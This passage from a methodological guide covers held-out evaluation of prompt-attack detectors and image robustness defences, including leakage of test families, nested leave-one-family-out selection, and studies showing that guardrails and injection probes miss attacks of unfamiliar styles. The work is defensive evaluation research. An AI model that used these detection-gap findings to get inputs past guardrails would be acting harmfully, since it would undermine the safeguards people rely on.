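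A claim that a family was unseen should therefore state the grouping rule and what related data remained in training. For example, "training and tuning included no encoded prompts but did include the same requests in plain text" is much more informative than "unseen attacks".

### How a held-out family leaks back

Examples from even a well-chosen held-out family can end up in training unnoticed, most simply as copies. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) finds that 27.0% of the 5,000 texts in a test collection are extra copies when differences in capitals and spacing are ignored. The detector under test compares inputs with a list of reference texts, and 73% of those reference texts appear word for word in the collection.

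Developers find near-duplicates by breaking each prompt into short, overlapping runs of characters or words and comparing the runs. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. With runs of eight characters and a cutoff of 0.8, *FUSE* (2026) reduces 200 test questions to 162 distinct ones. *Confidently Wrong* uses the same cutoff and finds no overlap between three sources of attacks.

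Jaccard similarity is low when a short test prompt sits inside a long training document. Containment, the share of the test prompt's runs of text that appear in the training document, avoids this problem. Either measure needs testing before use. Oblakov and colleagues abandoned an early rule based on runs of four characters because it removed 92% to 96% of their candidate training examples. They checked their final scan by planting test prompts in the training data. Exact copies had a containment of 1, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still reached at least 0.70.

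These scans miss translations and most paraphrases. Oblakov and colleagues found that 27.1% of a Russian set of injection prompts overlapped with their training data, but only 0.07% of an English set with translations of the same items did. Developers can decode all the prompts, translate them into one language and compare their meanings with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It is more reliable to record which original each prompt came from and keep every translation and disguised version on the same side of the split as its original.

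Automated attack generators can bring back a family that the team has removed. If the team asks a language model for varied jailbreaks, some may well use role-play, and many will if the instructions mention it. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GuardNet* that the model that wrote their test prompts may have reproduced publicly known attacks. The team should search the generator's instructions for the family's name or description, then label a random sample of the output by hand. If none of 300 sampled prompts belongs to the held-out family, the family's true share of the output is probably below 1%.

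It is harder to find out what a base model or a ready-made guardrail was trained on. *FUSE* notes that researchers can't measure this exposure from within a study. When developers publish their training data, others can at least search it. Liu found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code, in the training data of PIGuard. PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections, but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's at a 1% false positive rate.

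A familiar format may explain that gap better than memorized attacks do. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the output of simulated tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were absent from the training data. If a model's training data are secret, developers can test with privately written attacks or with attacks first published after the model's training cutoff.

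Developers who have read the test set can leak information from it without copying any prompts. Oblakov and colleagues made their test less independent by matching their training program to the keyboard disguise in the test. They acknowledge that three of their four internal test sets influenced development decisions and that they did not record how often they consulted each one.

They reserved the fourth set before development began and scored it once, after the guardrail was final. The guardrail caught 142 of 156 attacks, or 91%, within its 79% to 96% range on the three development sets. But it flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on two development sets. The replies were mostly role-play, which may explain the difference. A team can strengthen this check by having an outsider write and keep the test set, and by logging every use of it.

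### How much contamination inflates scores

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young reports that the accuracy of one model, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell by 57.2 percentage points, from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The smallest drop among the guardrails was 6.5 points.

About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guardrail that never flagged anything would therefore be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one, an apparent drop of 32 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell nearly as much, by 26.2 points, but Young's totals imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear decline. Qwen3Guard-8B did get worse, catching about 90% of the harmful public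 prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

The cause of that decline is unclear. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past guardrails, and some are hardly attacks, such as a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. Young acknowledges that the change of style could have caused the decline and that contamination is unproven.

Neves and colleagues report a larger drop in ProtectAI v2, one of the injection detectors that Liu tested. They measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. ProtectAI v2 scored 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from the public set JBB-Behaviors. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence of memorization.

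But the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, such as one for a phishing email, that don't try to override anyone's instructions, so an injection detector may never have been meant to flag them. The score of zero is also odd, because Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 over all thresholds, and a threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would give 0.67. The perfect score on the 50 prompts isn't evidence of memorization either without a search of ProtectAI v2's training data.

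Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for overlap with the test items, then rescored their guardrail without the overlapping items. On S-Eval, a public set of attacks, 10.0% of the items overlapped. All of them were in a single category whose jailbreak templates appeared word for word in the training data. Removing that category lowered the detection rate from 80.6% to 78.4%.

The guardrail caught 99.6% of the attacks in the removed category, and removing any category that easy would lower the average by about 2.2 points, whether or not the overlap made it easy. The drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of contamination. Rescoring was no more informative on the Russian injection set, where the guardrail had missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks. The detection rate barely changed, but the remaining prompts came from a collection that had also supplied training data. To measure the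 effect of the overlap, Oblakov and colleagues would have to retrain the guardrail without the copied material and test it on the same attacks.

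## Running a leave-one-family-out evaluation

After settling its family boundaries and removing leaks between families, a team still has to keep the test family out of both training and the choice of configuration. Suppose the invented team trains each of its 40 configurations eight times, leaving out a different family each time, and publishes the best configuration's average over the eight absent families. No detector has trained on its own test family, but the team has used results from all eight families to choose the configuration. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, that choice alone inflates the published average by the same 7.8 points.

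Nested selection removes this optimism. The team chooses a configuration afresh for each test family, using only the other seven.

### The procedure

The evaluation has an outer loop, which scores the defense on a held-out attack family, and an inner loop (steps 2 to 4), which chooses the configuration.

1. Set aside one attack family as the test family, along with one source of harmless prompts.
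2. Set aside one of the seven remaining families as the tuning family. Train all 40 configurations on the other six, set each threshold on harmless prompts, and measure each detection rate on the tuning family.
3. Repeat step 2 until each of the seven families has been the tuning family once.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest average detection rate over the seven tuning families.
5. Train that configuration on all seven families and set its threshold again.
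6. Score it once on the test family and on the harmless prompts from step 1. Change nothing afterwards.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with each of the other families as the test family. Report all eight detection rates and their average, with the false positive rates.

The eight scores may come from several configurations. This is acceptable because the evaluation is meant to test how the team chooses a configuration as well as the detectors those choices produce.

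### What to redo in every fold

Each pass through steps 1 to 6 is a fold. Within a fold, the test family must have no influence on any of these:

- the input features, layer and token position that the detector reads (a token is a word or part of a word)
- the averages and spreads that put the features on a common scale
- any recalibration of the scores, and the threshold
- the point at which training stops, and the checkpoint the team keeps
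- the wording of a judge prompt, and any example attacks in it
- extra training attacks that a program generates from existing ones

Choosing features before splitting the data can produce a high score even when the features carry no information about the labels. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate this with a constructed example of 60 cases, 10,000 features of pure noise and random labels. Choosing the features using all 60 labels gives a cross-validation accuracy of 93.3%. Choosing them again inside each fold gives 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

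Setting the threshold is easy to forget because it takes so little work. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, includes this step. For each of six attack families, the researchers retrained every detector on harmless traffic and the other five families, then reset its threshold on harmless traffic.

In the inner loop, the team can use early stopping, ending training when detection of the tuning family stops improving. Step 5 has no tuning family left, so the team can instead train for the average of the best step counts from the inner loop.

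Judge prompts are harder to handle, because a person who has read all eight families can't forget one of them. If whoever wrote the team's four wordings had already read the encoded prompts, the test isn't blind, even if the team chooses among the wordings without using the encoding family. The team can have someone write the wordings before reading any attacks, then use the same four in every fold. Or it can have a language model write new wordings in each fold from examples in the remaining families.

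These steps don't remove a family from a model that somebody else has already trained. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on websites, includes pretrained models that the researchers adjusted only by rescaling their scores and setting thresholds. When the threshold depends only on harmless requests, such a model makes the same decisions whichever family the researchers leave out, so its result on a "held-out" family is an ordinary test result.

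### Harmless prompts from unseen sources

Harmless prompts also come in families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, a study of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, left out a whole attack family in each fold but split the harmless prompts at random. The detector raised no false alarms in any fold, which is evidence about how it handles new harmless prompts of the same kinds, but not harmless prompts from a new source.

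False alarms on a new source can be far more common. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five types of probe on 29 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time and flagging any prompt that scored above 0.5. When they left out APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools, all five types flagged at least 97% of it. On another harmless tool-use collection, two types flagged less than 1% and the linear probe flagged 93%. But when they left out one collection of harmless Python prompts, no type flagged more than 1% of it, perhaps because similar Python collections were still in the training data.

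A team needs separate sets of harmless prompts for training, setting the threshold and testing, and the test prompts should come from a source not used for the other two sets. The team should not reset the threshold on the test source. David and colleagues kept their threshold fixed because, if they had reset it for each new dataset, their results would have reflected both the probe and a recalibration that a deployed probe might never get.

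Resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test, David and colleagues reset it to allow 1% false positives on each dataset held out of training. The linear probe caught an average of 38.9% of attacks, compared with 97.4% when every dataset was represented in training. This average covers only the seven datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts.

### The cost of nesting

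Without nesting, the invented team trains 40 configurations for each of eight absent families, or 320 detectors. With nesting, it trains 40 configurations for each of seven tuning families within each of eight folds, which is 2,240, and then retrains the eight winners. Baygin and colleagues give the general formula:

trainings = K_outer × (K_inner × N + 1)

K_outer and K_inner are the numbers of folds in the outer and inner loops, and N is the number of configurations. For the team, the total is 8 × (7 × 40 + 1) = 2,248. Repeating everything with five random seeds, to average out chance differences between training runs, would bring the total to 11,240.

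Whether this is practical depends on how long the defense takes to train. One machine could train 2,248 simple probes in about three days at two minutes each, but fine-tuning 2,248 language models at five hours each would take it about 15 months.

The team can halve the work without any loss by using each inner-loop detector in two folds. For example, a detector trained without encoding and role-play can supply a tuning score on role-play when encoding is the test family, and a tuning score on encoding when role-play is the test family. There are 28 pairs of families, so 28 × 40 = 1,120 trainings cover every inner loop.

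The team can also try fewer configurations. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a full search of 1,024 configurations takes 51,210 trainings, while a random search of 100 takes 5,010. Trying fewer risks missing a small group of good configurations. The team must also do any narrowing inside the fold, because dropping configurations that did badly on the test families would bring the leak back.

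The design that needs the least compute divides the families once into fixed blocks. The team might train all 40 configurations on four families, pick the one that performs best on two others, retrain it on those six and test it on the last two.

| Design | Trainings | Families used for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-family-out without nesting | 320 | 8, all of which also influenced the choice |
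| Nested | 2,248 | 8 |
| Nested, with each pair of absent families trained once | 1,128 | 8 |
| Nested, with 10 random configurations per fold | 568 | 8 |
| Fixed blocks of 4, 2 and 2 families | 41 | 2 |

Fixed blocks keep the test families out of every choice, so the score is still fair. But it depends on just two families, and a different pair could give a very different result. The choice of configuration also depends on only two families, and each candidate trains on four families instead of six. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several test groups for another reason. If information about the test data leaks into tuning, fitting several groups at once is harder than fitting one.

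Some researchers use fixed blocks. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a comparison of image classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of data, uses a fixed tuning group partly because rotating through all the groups takes more computation. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) draws its training and tuning prompts from three public datasets and tests on fixed collections from other sources. But its tuning prompts come from the same sources as its training prompts, so results on them can't show which configuration works best on a new source.

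If the defense needs no training, as with a judge prompt for an existing language model, nesting adds almost no computation. The team measures its 320 detection rates once and arranges them in a table with a column for each family. For each test family, it ignores that family's column, picks the configuration that does best on the other seven families, and then looks up that configuration's rate on the test family.

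Nesting may also be unnecessary when nobody will publish the score. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) takes the position in its title, which is about choosing a classifier. That can be done well without the unbiased performance estimate that a published robustness figure requires.

### Retraining on every family

Leaving known attacks out of training would weaken the product only if the team deployed one of the eight detectors from the outer loop, since each has a known gap. The team needs those detectors only for the estimate and can discard them afterwards. It then runs the inner loop once more with all eight families, which takes 320 trainings, and trains the winning configuration on all the data.

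The published figure estimates what share of attacks from an eighth family a detector will catch if the team uses the other seven to choose among 40 configurations by this rule and train the winner. It does not describe the final detector, which has trained on all eight families and may have a different configuration from those chosen in some of the folds. The 2018 study of nested cross-validation makes the same distinction, describing the outer loop as "estimating the performance of a method for fitting a model".

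The final detector will probably do slightly better on a new family than the estimate suggests, because it has seen one more family. However, adding related attacks can make a detector worse on a particular dataset, as in one of Fomin's results below. The team should also report which configuration won in each fold. The estimate is closely relevant to the final detector if the same configuration won all eight times, but if six different ones won, it is an average over quite different detectors.

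Once the team has retrained on all eight families, it can't use any of them to test the final detector on unfamiliar attacks. That test requires attacks from outside the suite, such as those that red-teamers devise after the freeze.

### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the most detailed use of this design on prompt attacks, treating each source dataset as a family. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text. Fomin merged two very similar password datasets, which left 17 families to hold out one at a time.

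The main detector is a linear probe that reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Fomin measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and testing, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training.

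Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 AUC points (one point is 0.01) across four language models from three model families. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, has the largest gap, although its published AUCs of 0.998 and 0.829 imply a gap of 16.9 points. Ordinary cross-validation alone would not have revealed the differences between the models, because all four had AUCs above 0.99.

The gaps for single datasets vary more. Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one with and without that dataset in the training data.

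| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction only | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

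The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps like Deepset's may be due to sampling. Enron's gap is a rise in false alarms, from 0.8% of emails to 17.4%.

The headline figure of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, pooling can lower the AUC even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. David and colleagues, who include Fomin, found a large effect in one nonlinear probe, whose AUC was 0.844 when averaged over datasets and 0.747 when pooled. Their linear probe's AUC dropped less, from 0.814 to 0.796, so pooling probably explains only a small part of Fomin's gap.

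### Why the probes did worse on new datasets

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can do well on familiar datasets by learning, for example, that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless. To test whether this shortcut was available, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same internal activity as the main probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many features that are mostly inactive. Guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time.

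This shows that a probe could recognize datasets, but not that doing so caused the gap. Fomin found 14 influential features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points. The gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, where recognizing the dataset isn't enough to give the right answer.

Fomin tried seven remedies, most of them standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. The table shows how each one changed overall performance on absent datasets.

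| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the model's activity that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
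| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Switch off 22 dataset-dependent features (tested on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to eliminating the gap, though Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better versions may exist. The second remedy is the most informative, because removing 16 random directions instead changed the result by only 0.02 points. This suggests that some of the activity that identifies a dataset also helps the probe recognize attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

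Fomin also left out whole categories of data. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. The drops were much smaller for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%), indirect injections (62.3% to 61.6%), and harmless text (94.2% to 90.5%). The two datasets of harmful requests look very similar inside the model, so a single dataset was too narrow a family for those requests because leaving it out kept similar data in training.

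Detection improved on one dataset, a collection of injections in emails called LLMail. It rose by 9.9 points when Fomin left out the two other datasets of indirect injections as well. The probe had apparently learned something from those two that didn't apply to LLMail.

All these results come from fixed collections of attacks. Fomin notes that a probe with a small gap could still fail against attackers who design prompts to evade it, and recommends adversarial testing as a separate check.

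### Choosing a layer with the held-out score

Fomin's comparison of four language models is not nested, because Fomin picked each model's layer and token position by accuracy on the same held-out datasets used to compute the published AUC. This would tend to raise the held-out AUCs and understate the gaps, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic. It had little effect on the main Llama result, for which Fomin used the last layer by default. That layer's held-out accuracy was half a point below the best layer's.

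However, the choice of layer and position can matter a lot. Across the seven combinations Fomin tried on Llama, average accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. A developer who published the 82.3% figure would have used all 17 datasets to choose the best combination.

The covered-column method gives a rough version of nested selection from Fomin's published figures. The table shows the result with LLMail as the test dataset.

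| Layer and position | Average, all 17 datasets | Average without LLMail | Accuracy on LLMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, end of the user's message | 82.3% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Layer 31, end of the user's message | 81.8% | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Layer 31, end of the whole prompt | 78.9% | 84.1% | 29.1% |

With LLMail included, a developer would choose the first row and report that the probe catches 84.0% of LLMail's attacks. Without LLMail, the developer would choose the third row, and the probe would catch 29.1%. Someone facing these attacks for the first time would have had to choose without LLMail.

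For each of the other 16 datasets, the choice is still layer 27. Choosing the layer this way gives an overall average of about 77%, 5 points below the 82.3% from choosing and reporting on the same datasets. The whole difference comes from LLMail, so another collection of datasets could give a much smaller or larger one. The calculation is also only partly nested, because the probes that supplied the other 16 scores had trained on LLMail. A fully nested version would retrain them without it.

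### How the selection rule changes the ranking of methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already shown in image classification that the way researchers choose configurations can change which method looks best. They studied domains, which are groups of images with a common style or origin, such as sketches and photographs. The classifier has to work on a domain absent from its training data. They compared 14 training methods on seven benchmarks, which took 58,000 trained models, and chose among 20 random configurations of each method by three rules:

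- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the configuration that does best on them. It assumes that the test domain will resemble the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation is the inner loop described above. It assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the configuration that does best on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that this is not a valid way to run a benchmark, and include it for comparison.

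Ordinary training on all the domains together averaged 66.6% under the first rule, 63.2% under the second and 68.7% under the third. The best method, CORAL, beat it by only 0.9, 1.8 and 0.5 points. Many papers had claimed larger gains for their methods.

The ranking changed most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between color and label differs between domains. IRM and ARM are methods designed for unfamiliar domains.

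| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| ARM | 56.2% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

ARM beats IRM by 4.2 points under the first rule, training-domain validation, but loses to it by 4.5 under the third, oracle selection. IRM's lead over ordinary training is 0.5 points under the first rule and 9.9 under the third. A researcher who used oracle selection for IRM and training-domain validation for ordinary training would report a lead of 16.2 points, most of it due to the mismatch. In the 2020 version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven benchmarks. IRM's average score ranked eighth under training-domain validation and second under oracle selection. Less than two points separated first place from last under either rule, so even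 a small amount of leakage could reorder the whole list.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method without a rule for choosing its configuration is incomplete. For a safety defense, this means developers should publish the selection rule along with the detector, and anyone comparing two defenses should use the same rule for both.

Their results also raise a doubt about the inner loop, because leaving out whole domains to choose a configuration worked worse than using a random fifth of the data from the familiar domains. For ordinary training, the deficit was 3.4 points, but it shrinks to 1.5 without Colored MNIST. *OoD-Bench* suggests this is because Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out greatly reduces the data for training each candidate. The invented team would still have six families, so the problem should be less severe.

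Some evidence from an unrelated field supports the other side. *Machine learning models for Si nanoparticle growth in nonthermal plasma* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, predictions for unfamiliar groups improved when the inner loop left out whole groups, as the outer loop did. A team can use either inner rule without bias, because neither involves the test family. But it should pick the rule in advance, since trying both and publishing the better outer score would be another form of tuning.

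Mixed rules also appear in comparisons of jailbreak detectors. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests a new detector by leaving out one attack family at a time and setting the threshold on the others. For the baseline, the researchers used the best of five window lengths on each held-out family, which is oracle selection. With the new detector at its standard setting, the baseline scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher in F1. That gap could come entirely from the choice of window, so the comparison doesn't show that the baseline is better. To find out, the researchers would have to choose the baseline's window on the remaining families too.

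## Holding out attack types from image and biometric defenses

Attack types are easier to tell apart in image and face recognition than in prompts. Moving an image's pixels is different from changing its colors, and a silicone mask is different from a printed photograph. By 2019, researchers in both fields were training defenses on some attack types and testing them on others.

### Training on one kind of alteration

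Most adversarial training uses one of two limits on how much an attacker may change a picture. The L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel. The L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained classifiers on attacks under each limit and on two other attacks, a spatial one that moves pixels and one that changes colors. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that each classifier got right under each attack.

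| Attack used in training | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recoloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| L∞ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| L2 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Spatial | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| Recoloring | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

Training on L∞ attacks provides most of the protection against recoloring that training on recoloring itself would, but almost no protection against the spatial attack. The spatial attack is therefore a much harder held-out test than recoloring for a team that trains on L∞ attacks. Training on recoloring gives little protection against L∞ attacks.

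A low score on an absent attack could also mean that the attack was simply too strong. The spatial attack wasn't, since the classifier trained on it got 53.9%. Comparing attacks of different strengths can mislead. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) tested an L2-trained classifier against L2 and L∞ attacks, each with a limit of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 87% under the L2 attack and 13% under the L∞ attack. But the L∞ attack was allowed much larger changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and moving each of them by 0.25 is an L2 change of about 13.9, or 55 times the L2 limit. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan nevertheless conclude from results like these that L∞ attacks are more dangerous.

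### ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that corrects for differences in attack strength. Developers may train defenses on L∞ and L2 attacks, then test them on six others: an L1 attack (which caps the sum of the changes), elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, fog, snow, and Gabor noise (a striped texture).

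To calibrate an attack, they trained classifiers of one fixed design on that attack and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached at each strength. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. A defense's score against the attack is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the defense's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the ATAs at the same strengths)

A score of 100 means that the defense did as well overall as classifiers trained on the attack. The researchers also picked each attack's six strengths so that its adversarial training accuracies (ATAs) fell roughly as they do for L∞ attacks. The strongest L∞ attack changes each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the commonly used limit. According to OpenAI's summary of the method, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*, a person can still classify a picture altered that much.

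The next table gives results for five of their classifiers on a 100-category version of ImageNet.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | UAR, L∞ attack | Mean UAR, six absent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, up to 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, up to 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, up to 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

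Training on one attack helped against the others, but strengthening L∞ training beyond 4 steps raised the L∞ score and lowered the score on absent attacks. Kang and colleagues give figures for twelve classifiers trained on a single attack, six for each limit. A team that chose among the twelve by L∞ score would pick the 16-step classifier, which scored 37.5 on the absent attacks, slightly below the average of 39.2 for all twelve. A team that chose by L2 score would pick the classifier that did best on the absent attacks, at 50.7. Training on both attacks together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9.

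Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023 and expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks. Eight are reserved for testing, and developers may tune their defenses on the other 11. This is a fixed-block design like the one in "Running a leave-one-family-out evaluation". However, the two blocks contain attacks that work in similar ways. One tuning attack warps the picture into whirlpools, and one test attack warps it elastically. In another such pair, one attack covers the picture with colored circles and the other with colored polygons. A defense tuned on the 11 will therefore have been tuned on attacks similar to some of the test attacks.

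The new score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength, not divided by ATA. Instead of calibrating with ATA, Kaufmann and colleagues checked that people could still recognize the altered pictures. Human accuracy fell only from 95.4% on unaltered pictures to 91.2% on altered ones. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, scored 1.6%. L∞ training raised this to 10.0%, and L2 training raised it to 13.9%.

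An average over eight attacks can depend heavily on one of them. DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model without adversarial training, had the highest average accuracy, 27.7%. A smaller model trained on L∞ attacks averaged 25.8%. Under the colored-polygon attack, DINOv2 got 46.2% of pictures right and the smaller model got 8.1%. Without that attack, the smaller model would average higher than DINOv2, 28.3% to 25.1%.

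DINOv2's lead may also be partly due to weak test attacks. All eight search for a harmful alteration with PGD, the step-by-step method that Croce and Hein found unreliable. When Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with L∞ changes of up to 4 steps, it kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under stronger attacks from AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't repeat this check on the eight test attacks, so it's unclear how much of its score DINOv2 would keep under a better search.

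### A bound for unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) formalizes when resistance to known attacks extends to others. For each picture x, S(x) is the set of altered versions the developers train against, and T(x) is the set the attacker can use. The attacker counts as unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. L_S and L_T are the classifier's average losses when the attacker picks the worst version of each picture from S(x) and T(x), respectively.

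The classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, by a function h. The variation V(h, T) is the largest distance between the features of two pictures in T(x), averaged over all x. The main result is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The reasoning is short. The worst picture in S(x) also belongs to T(x), so its features can't be further from those of the worst picture in T(x) than the variation allows. If the features are close together, the losses must be too.

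Developers can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T, so the bound is useful only under a further assumption. An "expansion function" s must exist such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h the developers might produce, and s must shrink to zero as its input does. Reducing variation on the known attacks then limits variation on the unknown ones. If the developers train only on unaltered pictures, V(h, S) is zero for every h, and no such function exists in general.

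Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for simple linear features and L∞ and L2 attacks. For neural networks, they have only measurements. Across 315 saved checkpoints for each training attack, variation on a larger set of L∞ or L2 changes never exceeded a modest multiple of the variation on the set of changes used in training. This is reasonable evidence for those two related attacks, but it can't establish the assumption for an attack that nobody has thought of. They also acknowledge the bound can be loose.

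The theory did lead to a useful training method, which penalizes variation on the known attacks. For one L2-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4% against an attacker who can use L2 or spatial changes, and from 0.3% to 11.8% against an attacker with four kinds of change. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, and some other classifiers lost about 10 points or more. The penalty's strength ranges from 0.1 to 1 across the published classifiers. If the researchers picked each strength by its results on the attacks left out of training, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

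### Perceptual training and a wider test

Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried to reduce the number of unforeseen attacks. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, limits how different an altered picture looks instead of how much its pixels change. It estimates visible difference by comparing a neural network's internal activity on the original and altered pictures. To match the strengths of the test attacks, the researchers showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether the two were the same, collecting about 1,000 answers for each strength of each attack.

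On 100 ImageNet categories, the classifier with perceptual training achieved 32.5% accuracy against five attacks absent from its training, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. A picture counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five attacks.

Nearly every image that was vulnerable to the held-out L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to a perceptual attack, so the training had largely covered those attacks already. Such broad coverage is a strength in a defense, but it means the test measured how much the training covered and gives little evidence about attacks outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues also built a more thorough perceptual attack than the fast version used in training, and it cut the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

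The method's lead was smaller on ImageNet-UA. Perceptual training averaged 48.6% and L2 training 39.2% on four of the original attacks, the ones neither classifier had trained on. Perceptual training scored 26.2% on the revised ImageNet-UA, or 29.5% with Dai and colleagues' penalty added. Kaufmann and colleagues give the best L2-trained classifier's score as 25.0% in one place and 22.6% in another. They chose that classifier by its results on the benchmark, which favors it, so the true lead may be a little larger.

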